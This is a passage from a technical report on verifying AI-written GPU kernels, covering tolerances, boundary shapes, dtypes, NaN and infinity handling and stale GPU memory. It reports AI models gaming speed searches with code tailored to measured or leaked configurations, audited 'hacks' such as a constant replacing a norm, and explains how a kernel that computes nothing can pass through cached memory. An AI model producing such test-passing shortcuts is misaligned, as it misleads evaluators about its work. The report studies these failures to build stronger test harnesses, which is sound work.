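| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85× | 0.85× |

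The stricter tolerance makes GPT-5.5's kernels look faster than PyTorch, although no kernel has changed. The average speedup covers only solved problems, and those that no longer count as solved mostly had slow kernels. Anyone comparing speedups therefore needs to know the tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues prefer 0.001 because they believe the stricter tolerance, 0.0001, rejects correct kernels that add numbers in a different order. Their estimate of the rounding error uses 0.00000012 for FP32's rounding unit, 2⁻²⁴, which is twice the true value. With the right value, adding a million numbers gives an expected error of about 0.00006, below the stricter tolerance. They also list softmax among the operations whose rounding error approaches 0.0001, but no output of KernelBench's softmax problem exceeds 0.000008 on any of their inputs, so a correct kernel can't be off by that much. The TF32 results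 are better evidence that 0.0001 is too strict for some correct kernels. The comparison itself doesn't show how many of the rejected kernels were correct.

Tightening a very loose tolerance is still worthwhile. Du and colleagues found that Zhang and colleagues' harness detected 8.5 percentage points more of the planted faults than the original check did. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 accounted for 4.5 points and the new inputs for 4.0. But Shah and Shrestha found that of the 1,487 kernels that passed at 0.01 and failed their stricter checks, 1,263 also passed at KernelBench's tighter tolerances, including 0.0001 for FP32. Many of these fail checks that don't involve a tolerance.

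The reference is sometimes less accurate than the kernel being tested. *Beyond atol and rtol* gives an example from the gradient of a normalization operation in BF16. The correct value is about 0.0014649. A kernel from the Liger library returned 0.0014648, while PyTorch's BF16 reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. PyTorch's default tolerances reject the kernel. Du and colleagues found two KernelBench networks whose FP32 references differ from the same references computed in FP64 by more than the benchmark allows. A harness can avoid this by computing the reference in FP64, though this takes more time and memory.

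The tolerance can also adapt to each problem. *Beyond atol and rtol* describes a proposal for AMD's kernel library that sets

atol = f · 2^⌊log₂ max|r|⌋ · max(u_c, 2u_o, K·u_acc)

Here *f* is a safety factor, *K* is the number of terms in each sum, and the three *u* values are the rounding units of the formats used for computing, storing the output and summing. The middle factor is the largest correct value rounded down to a power of two. For the softmax problem with FP32 sums, the middle factor is 0.0000038 and the last factor is 0.023, so with *f* = 1 the absolute tolerance is about 0.00000009. This is small enough to reject all the faulty kernels in the table above.

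*MKEvolve* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that write kernels, instead measures how much correct runs differ. It sets the tolerance for each operation to the largest error in 20 such runs plus three standard deviations. This needs no formula, but the tolerance depends on the inputs used for calibration. For the normalization gradient, *Beyond atol and rtol* reports that correct kernels need a tolerance of 0.00625 on normally distributed inputs and 0.125 on rows that are nearly zero. A tolerance calibrated on normally distributed inputs would therefore reject correct kernels when tested on near-zero rows.

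The tool in *Beyond atol and rtol* avoids this problem by calculating a separate error limit for each output element from the actual input. It caught 50 of 53 planted faults. The best of 400 fixed tolerance settings caught 31 when it could reject no more than 1% of correct runs on any kind of input. But someone has to write a special reference for each operation that states where the kernel rounds and to which format.

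## Tensor shapes and number formats

A harness that tests one shape in one dtype can't find faults that affect the output only at other tensor sizes or in other dtypes, whatever values it draws and however strict its tolerance.

### Blocks, leftover elements and masks

A kernel usually processes a tensor in blocks of a fixed size. If a row has 1,000 elements and a block holds 1,024, the last 24 positions are padding. The kernel uses a mask, a true-or-false value for each position, to mark which positions hold real elements. It reads memory only where the mask is true, puts a filler value in the other positions, and skips those positions when it stores the result.

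The right padding value depends on the operation. A sum needs 0, a product needs 1 and a maximum needs −∞, because these values leave the result unchanged. Softmax adds up exponentials, so it also needs −∞, whose exponential is 0. Triton blocks must hold a power-of-two number of elements, so the kernel in Triton's softmax tutorial rounds each row length up to the next power of two and fills the extra positions with −∞.

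If the row length is a multiple of the block size, the mask is true everywhere and the filler never enters the computation. A kernel with the wrong filler, or with no mask, still gives the right answer. Benchmark sizes are often such multiples. For example, KernelBench's softmax rows hold 393,216 elements, which is 384 blocks of 1,024.

### A softmax kernel that pads with zeros

Suppose a softmax kernel pads the row (1, 2, 3) to a block of four with 0 instead of −∞. The exponentials of the three numbers add up to 30.19, so the largest output should be 20.09/30.19, or 0.665. The kernel also adds the exponential of the padding, which is 1, and returns 20.09/31.19, or 0.644. The error is large enough that a test would catch it even with a tolerance of 0.01. A row of 256 elements in a block of 256 needs no padding, so the fault doesn't affect the output.

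An odd size alone is not enough to reveal the fault. The next table gives typical errors for inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

| Row length | Block | Padding | Relative error | Largest absolute error | At 0.01 | At 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 64 | 31 | 35% | 0.016 | fails | fails |
| 256 | 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | passes | passes |
| 1,000 | 1,024 | 24 | 1.4% | 0.00002 | passes | passes |
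| 1,023 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.06% | 0.0000009 | passes | passes |
| 1,025 | 2,048 | 1,023 | 37% | 0.0006 | passes | fails |
| 8,193 | 16,384 | 8,191 | 37% | 0.00007 | passes | passes |

The relative error grows with the share of the block that is padding. The absolute error also shrinks as rows get longer, because softmax outputs do. The best test for this fault is therefore a short row just above a power of two. The error is about 600 times as large in a row of 1,025 elements as in a row of 1,023.

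The input values matter too. Adding the same number to every input doesn't change softmax's output, so (−3, −2, −1) should also give 0.665. The faulty kernel returns 0.237, because the padding's exponential is now larger than any of the real ones. Subtracting 5 from every number in the 1,000-element row raises the largest error to about 0.001, which the stricter tolerance catches. Lowering the inputs helps when the harness can't use a short row, but not when rows fill their blocks.

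### Which sizes to test

*Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* lists 1, primes, and powers of two plus or minus one as boundary shapes. Each can expose different mistakes, and two further kinds of size are worth adding:

| Size | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| 1 | Division by *n* − 1, and code that mishandles a dimension PyTorch would stretch to match another tensor |
| A prime, such as 7 or 1,823 | Missing or wrong masks for almost any block size, since a prime is a multiple only of 1 and itself |
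| A power of two minus one, such as 1,023 | Masks that are off by one, and code that loads four numbers at a time and runs past the end |
| A power of two plus one, such as 1,025 | Launch code that rounds the number of blocks down, and wrong filler values |
| Unequal dimensions, such as 33 × 65 | Swapped rows and columns, which a square matrix can hide |
| Several blocks and a remainder, such as 2,500 | Mistakes in combining the results of different blocks |

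The last row matters because small sizes hide some faults. One of the faulty kernels in Sarkar's experiments multiplies matrices in steps and overwrites the running total at each step instead of adding to it. If the whole sum fits into one step, the answer is correct. Sarkar's results list the kernel as failing for K above 1, where K is the number of products in each sum. This must be right, since a sum with one term has no earlier total to overwrite. The companion paper, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, instead lists K = 1 as a size that reveals the fault. An attention kernel that omits the division by √D is also correct when D is 1.

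Reading past the end of a tensor doesn't always cause a crash, so the harness can't rely on error messages to find missing masks. Veit cites a comparison in which about 1,700 out-of-range accesses raised errors on NVIDIA and Intel hardware but not on an AMD GPU.

Leftover elements also cause errors in professional libraries. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, compared their own matrix multiplications with those of cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that PyTorch calls for this operation. At some shapes, cuBLAS left out the last few of the K products in each sum. The number left out was always the remainder after dividing K by 64. For example, with K = 11,528, each sum was missing eight products in 32 × 32, 64 × 64 and 128 × 128 outputs. Of the 885 output shapes they tried, 363 lost products for at least one value of K in one version of the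 library, and 416 did in another.

A harness that uses cuBLAS as its reference at such a shape could reject a correct kernel. With normally distributed inputs and K = 11,528, eight missing products typically change an output by about 2.8. A typical output has a magnitude of about 107, so a relative tolerance of 0.01 permits an error of about 1.1. A candidate that calls cuBLAS itself could produce the same error as the reference and pass. Computing the reference in FP64 on the CPU avoids both problems.

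### Tensors with gaps or reordered elements in memory

Two tensors with the same shape and values can have different layouts in memory. For each dimension, PyTorch records a stride, the distance in memory from one element to the next. In a contiguous tensor, the elements of each row are adjacent and the rows follow one another without gaps. Transposing a matrix changes its strides without moving the data.

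The transpose of a 2 × 3 matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) has rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), but memory still holds 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. A kernel that ignores strides would read the transpose's rows as (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6).

The kernel in Triton's softmax tutorial uses the stride to find the start of each row, then reads the row's elements as if they were adjacent in memory. It would give wrong results for a transposed matrix. The tutorial's 1,823 × 781 test matrix checks the padding, but it is contiguous, so the test can't catch this error.

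AI models make similar mistakes. Zang and colleagues list errors with non-contiguous memory among the recurring failures on their benchmark. These errors affect operations such as `as_strided`, which lets a user set the strides directly.

A harness can cover the common non-contiguous layouts with a transposed tensor and a slice that takes every second column. It should compare the kernel's output with the reference's output on each. The kernel may use the strides, copy the data into a contiguous tensor first, or raise an error if its input contract covers only contiguous tensors. Copying takes time, so the harness should include it in the speed measurement if the contract allows non-contiguous inputs.

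It is hard to estimate how many faults such tests would catch. Sarkar's input generator varies the strides, but the software that passes the tensors to the kernel makes them contiguous first.

### Sarkar's test with varied shapes and dtypes

To measure what varied shapes and dtypes can catch, Sarkar used 15 correct kernels and nine with deliberately planted mistakes of a kind that AI models make. For each kernel, the test harness drew sizes from a list of boundary and ordinary values, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. It ran 30 tests in FP32 and 30 in FP16 and compared the outputs with an FP64 calculation rounded to the dtype under test. The harness caught all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones.

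The clearest evidence that test shapes should vary comes from a Triton softmax kernel with the wrong filler, the same fault as in the example above. It failed 13 of 30 tests with sizes from the mixed list, six of ten with boundary sizes alone (1, 3 and 7), and none of ten with regular sizes alone. A row of one element exactly fills a block of one, so the fault can't show at size 1. This probably explains most of the boundary tests that the kernel passed.

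Sarkar's comparison with ordinary testing is less convincing. Sarkar lists all nine faulty kernels as passing a test at one fixed shape, but one of them omits the factor of 0.5 from GELU and so returns twice the right value. For an input of 1, it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, an error too large for any tolerance used in KernelBench. In the companion paper, regular sizes caught this fault every time. Varying the shape does help catch faults that depend on shape, which Sarkar identifies as those in softmax and matrix multiplication.

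The harness accepted all 15 correct kernels, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A harness that rejected 10% of correct kernels would still accept 15 in a row about 21% of the time.

### Speedups that disappear at other sizes

Sarkar's faults were honest mistakes. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) studied what happens when a search rewards speed at a few known settings, using 10 scientific and 12 cryptographic tasks on an Apple M1 Pro chip. In each round, an AI model (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5) proposed a new kernel, and the search kept it if it was correct and faster than the current one. Gallego then tested the winner on a configuration the search had never used, which could be a new size, modulus or distribution of input values.

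In 53 runs, the winning kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the measured configurations. Sixteen of these wins (30%) did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Gallego's audit gives these causes:

| Cause | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Code tuned for the measured configurations and slow on others | 9 |
| Wrong answers on the held-out configuration | 2 |
| A method suited only to the measured sizes or data | 3 |
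| No room for improvement on the held-out configuration | 2 |

Only two of the 16 kernels gave wrong answers. One of these, a sampling kernel by Claude Opus 4.7 with code for dimensions 8, 16 and 32, was 10.6 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured configurations. The other 14 kernels were correct but lost their speed advantage, and ten were slower than the starting kernel. GPT-5.5's 3D Fourier transform was 2.95 times as fast on the measured sizes but ran at 0.23 times the original speed on the held-out size. A harness that tests only correctness on held-out shapes would accept all 14, so harnesses should also measure speed on those shapes.

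The held-out size can determine which code a test runs. For two grid simulations, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for power-of-two widths such as 256 and 1,024. Gallego's held-out grids were 192 and 1,536 wide, so those tests ran the slower general code. A held-out width of 512, also a power of two, would have been easier to guess.

Three task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration, and some models wrote special code for it. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, all four special cases disappeared. One kernel's held-out speedup fell from 2.31× to 0.68×. The 30% figure counts the kernels with leaked answers as successes, so it understates how often models tailored code to the test. But it also includes two kernels that had nothing wrong with them. The figure comes from one chip and a single search for each task and model, so repeating the searches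 could change it noticeably.

Selection probably accounts for much of this behavior. In an experiment in *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), models wrote CUDA kernels without a search, for three operations at ten input sizes. The models used nearly the same settings whatever size the prompt gave, and the share of correct kernels stayed about the same. For matrix multiplication, three settings accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. But GPT-5.5 wrote its ReLU shortcut for one exact shape in a single turn, so this behavior doesn't always require a search.

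### The dispute over kernels for a single shape

Zhang and colleagues keep KernelBench's shapes fixed in their hidden tests. They argue that hand-written kernels beat general libraries by relying on known dimensions, and that testing at other shapes would measure robustness instead of optimization. Their main example is a kernel whose loop runs exactly 64 times, once per channel, so the compiler can unroll it.

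This kernel also works with fewer than 64 channels, because it leaves the loop early, but it silently ignores any beyond the 64th. Another kernel that Zhang and colleagues accept hard-codes the length of a network's internal vectors as 128. The benchmark uses 128, but the reference code's default is 512, and at that length the kernel would leave out three quarters of the terms in each sum.

Veit takes the stricter view that a kernel must give correct results for every shape it is said to support, and that the harness must check this on shapes outside the benchmark. For a kernel said to multiply matrices of any size, Veit's test draws random sizes that the benchmark doesn't use. A kernel with a fast path for the benchmark's sizes and broken code for the rest fails this standard.

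The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Veit's contracts can cover a small set of shapes. In one example, an attention kernel has to support only vectors of length 64, 128 and 256, and must raise an error for any other length. The unrolled loop is therefore correct if its contract covers exactly 64 channels, and failing it at 96 would be a false alarm. The same kernel is faulty if the contract requires it to support any number of channels.

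Zhang and colleagues accept a kernel that returns wrong numbers for 96 channels, which is outside its supported shapes, while Veit's example would require an error. Veit's requirement is safer and adds almost no overhead. Before starting the kernel, the launch code can compare the dimensions with the supported ones and, if they don't match, raise an error or call PyTorch instead. This doesn't change the fast loop.

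Veit's reading of past benchmark results is harder to defend. It treats the failure of AI-written KernelBench kernels at other sizes as a breach of an implicit contract to work at every size, although KernelBench deliberately fixed its shapes and never required this. Gallego's task specifications, by contrast, explicitly required kernels to work for general parameters. Many winning kernels met this requirement in form, with a slow general path beside the fast one. A written contract therefore needs tests to enforce it, and if speed matters at every size, the contract has to include speed.

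For a kernel that will run in a real model, the intended use can determine much of the contract. The number of channels is normally fixed in a given model, so specializing to it is harmless. The number of rows often changes because a server batches different numbers of requests. A sensible test harness would fix the number of channels and vary the number of rows, including 1 and values just above a power of two.

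*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) describes a benchmark that takes its shapes from production workloads and checks each shape separately. Of the 683 failures it recorded, 365 occurred because no compiled kernel existed for the shape. Checking only that the code loads would have missed these. Another 257 were incorrect numerical results.

Specializing also does not always help much. When Agarwal and colleagues tried 12 block sizes on each of nine kernels, the total gain was 1.2%. The models' usual choice was already the best or within 2% of it for seven of the nine. In the experiment with ten input sizes, by contrast, an automatic search found settings that made the kernels faster. The benefit of a narrow contract therefore has to be measured for each kernel.

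### Dtypes and the input contract

Testing in FP16 or BF16 can expose faults that don't appear in FP32. Suppose a kernel adds 4,096 ones sequentially and keeps the running total in the dtype of its input. In FP32 the total is 4,096. In FP16 it sticks at 2,048, because the next FP16 number is 2,050 and 2,049 rounds down to 2,048. In BF16 it sticks at 256 for the same reason. Keeping the total in FP32 fixes the fault for both formats.

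A test in one low-precision format doesn't replace a test in another. This kernel sums 1,000 ones correctly in FP16 but returns 256 in BF16. Sarkar's harness used FP16 in place of BF16 because its Python software had no BF16 type, so it would miss a fault like this. The fault also appears only when the sum is long enough, so small boundary shapes alone won't reveal it.

Many AI-written kernels accept only FP32, often because the benchmark asked for nothing else. Some check the dtype and raise an error for FP16. Others read the memory as if it held FP32 numbers, which turns each pair of FP16 numbers into one meaningless value. Whether either behavior is a fault depends on the contract, as it does for shapes:

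| What the kernel does with FP16 input | Contract covers FP32 only | Contract covers FP32 and FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns an accurate result | acceptable | correct |
| Raises an error | correct | faulty |
| Returns wrong numbers without an error | unsafe | faulty |

If the task asked only for FP32, counting an error on FP16 as a failure would be a false alarm. Any test suite that adds dtypes to an existing benchmark may report such false alarms. Some kernels flagged in KernelMutate, for example, failed only in lower-precision formats. If a harness tests FP16 and BF16 support, the prompt should request it and give the model a reference for each format. The harness should also report refusals separately from wrong numbers, since only wrong numbers can corrupt a computation unnoticed.

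Wrong numbers may also come from software underneath the kernel. Veit cites a finding that a conversion operation on Huawei's Ascend chips switched data to a lower-precision type instead of raising an error. Zang and colleagues found incompatibilities in at least ten of their 110 operations on another platform, Iluvatar CoreX, two of which involved incomplete support for BF16 or complex numbers. They argue that such failures should not count against the AI model. A simple way to identify these failures is to run a known correct kernel in the same dtype on the same platform.

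## NaN, infinity, zero and other extreme inputs

FP32, FP16 and BF16 all have special codes for plus infinity, minus infinity and NaN. The infinities represent results too large to store, or a nonzero number divided by zero. NaN represents results with no meaningful value, such as 0/0, ∞ − ∞, 0 × ∞ or the square root of −1. The largest finite number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in FP32 and 65,504 in FP16, so an exponential overflows once its input exceeds about 88.7 in FP32 or 11.1 in FP16.

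Almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN. A single NaN in the left matrix of a multiplication makes a whole row of the product NaN, and a single NaN in a softmax row does the same to that row of the output. An infinity can disappear during a calculation, because 1/∞ and e^−∞ are both zero.

### How NaN affects the comparison rule

Under IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, NaN is unequal to everything, including itself. By default, `torch.allclose` therefore rejects a kernel that returns NaN exactly where the reference does. The option `equal_nan=True` changes this:

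| Reference | Candidate | Default | `equal_nan=True` |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaN | NaN | rejects | accepts |
| NaN | 0 | rejects | rejects |
| 5 | NaN | rejects | rejects |
| ∞ | ∞ | accepts | accepts |
| ∞ | −∞ | rejects | rejects |
| 5 | ∞ | rejects | rejects |

A harness with its own comparison code can pass a kernel that wrongly returns NaN or infinity. If the harness rejects a kernel only when the largest error is greater than the tolerance, a NaN output passes, because the error is also NaN and the "greater than" comparison is false. The test |r − c| ≤ atol + rtol·|c|, where r is the reference output and c is the candidate's, can accept an infinite c because both sides are then infinite. PyTorch prevents this by also requiring the difference to be finite.

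### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Input | Correct output | Faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU uses a maximum that drops NaN | NaN | NaN | 0 |
| Softmax doesn't subtract the maximum | (100, 99) | (0.73, 0.27) | (NaN, NaN) |
| A row is divided by its norm with no protection against zero | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (NaN, NaN) |
| Normalization leaves out ε | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | (NaN, NaN) |
| Multiplication by 10¹⁰ treats very small numbers as zero | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 0 |

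Only the first fault needs a non-finite input. The third row assumes a reference like PyTorch's `normalize` function, which divides by the larger of the norm and 10⁻¹².

It is easy to write code that accidentally replaces a NaN with an ordinary number. When one argument is NaN, CUDA's `fmaxf` returns the other, while PyTorch's ReLU keeps the NaN. The expression `x > 0 ? x : 0` also loses the NaN, but `x < 0 ? 0 : x` keeps it. The fused GPT-5.5 kernel that Zhang and colleagues present as a real improvement in BF16 uses `fminf` and `fmaxf` to limit values to the range −1 to 1. A NaN therefore becomes −1, and the next step turns it into about −0.30. The kernel then normalizes that value with the rest of its group, so the whole group contains ordinary numbers, whereas in PyTorch it would all be NaN.

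The softmax fault affects finite inputs, so a kernel's author can't dismiss it as a question of how to handle NaNs. Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests can't reveal the fault in KernelBench's softmax problem, because even the tripled inputs stay below 3. Veit proposes testing such operations on values ranging from 50 below to 50 above various centers.

The last fault involves subnormal numbers, which in FP32 lie between about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude. Some kernels flush them to zero for speed. An ordinary tolerance can't detect this, because a subnormal number differs from zero by far less than any absolute tolerance in use. Veit's contracts accept either behavior as long as the kernel declares which one it follows.

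An added ε can also make a candidate disagree with the reference. Li and colleagues tested a candidate for KernelBench's Frobenius norm problem that adds 10⁻¹² before taking the reciprocal square root, which the reference doesn't do. On subnormal inputs, at all 1.88 billion output positions, one program returned infinity and the other didn't. The infinite output was probably the reference's, though the saved error message doesn't show which it was. The squares of such small numbers underflow to zero, so the reference divides by zero, while the candidate divides by 10⁻⁶ and returns a number close to zero. If all the inputs were equal, the true answer would be about 0.00002, so both programs would be wrong. For a tensor this size, the candidate runs PyTorch code instead of its custom kernel, so the disagreement isn't evidence against the kernel.

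### The cumulative product that stops at zero

GPT-5.5's cumulative-product kernel, one of the four hacks in Zhang and colleagues' audit, stops processing each row once the running product is exactly zero and leaves the rest of the row at zero. With inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the product usually underflows to zero after about 100 of the 32,768 steps, because the natural logarithm of such inputs averages −1.

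The two AI judges gave different reasons for calling this a hack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that the kernel would wrongly leave zeros in the output for inputs such as values of 1 or more. This is mistaken for sequential multiplication, because a product that has reached zero stays there whatever finite numbers follow, and a product that never reaches zero never triggers the stop. GPT-5.5 gave a better reason, which is that a later NaN or infinity should turn the product into NaN:

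| Input | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | ∞ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential product | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | NaN | NaN |
| GPT-5.5's kernel | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying finite numbers in parallel can produce NaN where multiplying them in sequence does not. For example, the exact product of 10⁻³⁰, 10⁻²⁰, 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ is 1. Multiplying from left to right in FP32 gives 0, but a program that multiplies the first pair and the last pair separately gets 0 × ∞, which is NaN. If the reference multiplied in pairs, a harness could reject a sequential kernel for returning 0, even though both results are wrong.

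The kernel is therefore correct if the input contract covers only finite inputs and permits sequential multiplication. It is wrong if the contract requires NaN to propagate, and fixing it would make it much slower, because it would have to read the rest of every row to look for non-finite values. KernelBench's problem file doesn't specify which contract applies, so "hack" seems too strong a label for the output, though the speed measurement is a separate question.

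When the inputs are tripled, their logarithms average ln 3 − 1, or about +0.10, so their product grows and typically overflows after about 900 steps. The harness dropped the tripled version for this reason. Zhang and colleagues say the kernel passed because products underflow on all four versions of the inputs, but that can't be right for the tripled one.

### The NetVLAD norm replaced by a constant

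NetVLAD assigns image features to 32 clusters and, for each cluster, sums the features' differences from the cluster's center into a residual vector. The reference scales each residual to length 1, joins them into one vector and divides that vector by its norm. When every residual has length 1, the joined vector's norm is √32, so Gemini Flash's kernel multiplies by 1/√32 without computing the norm.

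The shortcut fails when a residual is zero, or so short that PyTorch's minimum divisor of 10⁻¹² takes effect. The residual then stays shorter than 1, and the norm is less than √32. With 512 numbers per residual, the errors are roughly:

| Clusters with a zero residual | True norm | Kernel's output too small by | Typical error per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.66 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.57 | 1.6% | 0.0001 |
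| 16 | 4 | 29% | 0.003 |
| 31 | 1 | 82% | 0.04 |

At Zhang and colleagues' tolerance of 0.001, the kernel would still pass a test with one empty cluster. With eight empty clusters, the typical error rises to about 0.0012, so the kernel would fail. Fewer empty clusters may be enough, because the largest numbers in the output have larger errors.

The cumulative-product kernel is acceptable under a contract limited to finite inputs, but this one isn't, since finite inputs can produce an empty cluster. NetVLAD assigns features with a softmax, so every cluster gets some share of every feature, though the share drops below 10⁻¹² when a cluster's score is about 28 lower than the best one. The benchmark's random inputs don't cause this, but a trained network with very sharp assignments could. A contract could exclude such cases, but the caller would have trouble checking the condition because it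 concerns values inside the computation. The kernel's total speedup was only 1.1×, so computing the norm would be the better choice.

### Comparing outputs that contain NaN or infinity

Li and colleagues use a rule that suits these inputs:

1. The candidate must return NaN in exactly the same positions as the reference.
2. Infinities must match in both position and sign.
3. The remaining, finite values must agree within the tolerance.

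If the reference itself fails to run, they record the test as inconclusive and don't count it against the candidate.

The harness in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* failed any output that contained NaN, so it rejected most correct kernels when the inputs contained NaN. The paper proposes accepting a NaN where the reference also returns one.

Injecting too many extreme values can hide bugs. The same paper describes a test that replaces 5% of the input with NaN, infinities or zeros. At that rate, nearly every softmax row of 256 numbers becomes all NaN, and a kernel that returns NaN everywhere would match the reference on those rows. Putting one NaN in each of a few rows and leaving the others finite is a better test, because the harness can then check that each NaN spreads through its own row but not into others.

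### When to discard an input

Zhang and colleagues' filter drops inputs if the reference fails or returns a non-finite value. It removed only two versions. One was the negated version of problem 98, which takes logarithms of probabilities. Discarding it was right because negative probabilities are meaningless. The other was the tripled version of the cumulative product, whose values grow so large that infinity is the correct FP32 result. The harness could have kept that version by checking that the infinities matched, with some tolerance for where each row first overflows.

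This filter can also keep inputs that it should discard. The two KernelBench networks in which Du and colleagues found inaccurate FP32 references both pass it because their outputs are finite, even though one network's outputs reach 10²⁰ and the other's are off by up to 0.74. A harness can tell these situations apart by also running the reference in FP64 and rounding the result to the tested dtype:

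| Input | FP32 reference | Rounded FP64 result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains NaN or infinity | NaN or infinity | the same | keep if the contract requires propagation |
| Finite | NaN or infinity | the same | keep if the contract covers this input |
| Finite | NaN or infinity | finite | discard, or use the FP64 result |
| Finite | finite but inaccurate | finite | discard, or use the FP64 result |

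Discarding every NaN would be a serious mistake when the contract requires propagation, because it would remove the tests that check for propagation. Shah and Shrestha give a practical reason for the requirement. While they were training a model with 1.1 billion parameters, a drifting parameter made the model's internal state grow uncontrollably, and a NaN appeared near step 250. Their kernels passed the NaN on, so they noticed the fault and fixed it. A kernel that replaced NaN with an ordinary number would have let training continue on corrupted values.

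A kernel can reasonably propagate non-finite values, mask them in a documented way, or raise an error, and Veit's contracts allow all three. A kernel breaks such a contract only if it replaces non-finite values without declaring a policy.

### Shah and Shrestha's verifier

Shah and Shrestha turned Veit's contract classes into a verifier with twelve checks and audited 2,638 previously accepted kernels, to which ten of the checks apply. One check places NaNs and infinities at known positions in the input and requires the non-finite values in the output to match the reference exactly in position and sign. More kernels failed this check than any other. The 868 that failed were 34.2% of those it applied to.

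This one check has a large effect on the overall results:

| Kernels with | All checks | Without the non-finite check |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 1,639 (62.1%) | 1,132 (42.9%) |
| A failure that no tolerance could excuse | 1,043 (39.5%) | 229 (8.7%) |

Besides non-finite values, the second row covers kernels that give different results on repeated runs, reuse a shared output buffer, cause a CUDA error or fail to run. It leaves out 238 kernels that handle subnormal numbers differently from the reference, because Shah and Shrestha accept that flushing subnormals to zero can be a convention. Including these kernels would raise the figure from 39.5% to 43.7%.

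They argue for testing NaN inputs because each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, and that module defines the correct behavior. If the module propagates NaN and the kernel returns an ordinary number, the behavior has changed, even if someone prefers the new behavior.

This is a fair standard for a drop-in replacement, but PyTorch's behavior varies across hardware. Veit cites findings that batch normalization on an AMD GPU replaced NaN with values interpolated from nearby data, and that a reshape on Apple hardware turned NaN into zero. A specification copied from PyTorch's behavior would therefore change with the platform. For someone who can guarantee finite inputs, the figures without the non-finite check are more relevant. The failure rate also depends on the collection of kernels. In 213 CUDA kernels from Sakana AI, Shah and Shrestha report nine failures for subnormals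 and none for NaN or infinity, excluding the precision checks.

Some of the faults they found occur even when the input contains no NaN. One accepted kernel for RMS normalization, which divides a row by its root mean square, returned NaN when the inputs were around 10⁶. Their squares are around 10¹², far below FP32's limit, so a correct FP32 kernel handles them correctly. Li and colleagues used only finite inputs in their tests and found mismatched NaN or infinity positions in 41 of the 548 kernels that had passed five ordinary random draws.

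### Why correct kernels disagree near overflow

Not every such mismatch proves a fault, because the order of operations can decide whether a sum overflows. Take two copies of 3 × 10³⁸ and two of −3 × 10³⁸, which add up to zero:

| Order of addition in FP32 | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive and negative numbers alternate | 0 |
| Both positive numbers first, then the negative ones one at a time | ∞ |
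| Each pair of equal numbers separately, then the two totals | NaN |

All three orders are legitimate, but with any one of the kernels as the reference, the rules for NaN and infinity together would reject the other two. In Li and colleagues' tests, kernels labelled as correct failed 14 times on near-overflow inputs, six times because of NaN positions and eight times because of the tolerance.

When all the inputs to a sum have the same sign, no partial sum can exceed the total in magnitude, so either every order of addition overflows or none does, unless the total is very close to the limit. But two correct methods can still overflow on different inputs. The norm of (3 × 10²⁰, 4 × 10²⁰) is 5 × 10²⁰, which FP32 can store. A kernel that squares the numbers directly overflows and returns infinity, while one that first divides by the largest number returns the right answer. If the reference uses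 the direct method, the harness rejects the correct result.

The input contract can prevent such disputes by limiting the magnitude of the inputs. Veit gives the example |x| < 10³. This limit rules out overflow in FP32 sums and norms of ordinary length, but FP16 sums can still overflow. For instance, 4,096 values of 20 have a mean of 20, but their sum is 81,920, which exceeds FP16's maximum. A kernel that keeps the total in FP16 therefore returns infinity for the mean. The contract allows this input, so the harness should reject the kernel.

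## Fresh memory for every trial

The tests described so far vary the contents of the input tensors. A kernel's output can also depend on what earlier computations left in the GPU's memory. In the worst case, this lets a kernel pass on every input without computing anything.

### How a kernel that computes nothing can pass

Requesting GPU memory from the driver is slow, so PyTorch manages its own supply with a caching allocator. When a program deletes a tensor, the allocator keeps the memory and gives it to a later tensor that fits, without erasing the old contents. PyTorch's developers ran into this caching in their benchmark suite. PyTorch's *Fix GPU memory leak introduced by correctness checking* explains that deleting a tensor does not free its GPU memory until the program also calls `torch.cuda.empty_cache()`.

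Kernels commonly create their output with `torch.empty`, which reserves memory without writing to it. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplication, an empty kernel can then pass as follows:

1. The reference writes its answer, 67 megabytes of FP32 numbers, to a block of GPU memory.
2. The harness saves a copy of the answer, for example in the CPU's memory, and deletes the original tensor.
3. The allocator marks the block as free but leaves the numbers in it.
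4. The candidate calls `torch.empty` for an output of the same size and gets the same block.
5. The candidate returns this output without writing anything.
6. The harness compares the output with the saved copy and finds no difference.

The trick needs two copies of the answer, because the allocator cannot give the candidate the memory of a tensor that the harness is still keeping for the comparison. A second copy can exist by accident. For example, ReLU returns inputs between 0 and 1 unchanged, so any discarded copy of such an input already contains the right answer.

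Stale memory can also hide an honest mistake. The textbook matrix multiplication that launches nine blocks for a 100 × 100 output never writes 784 of the output's cells. If that memory still holds the reference's answer, those cells match too, and the test misses the bug.

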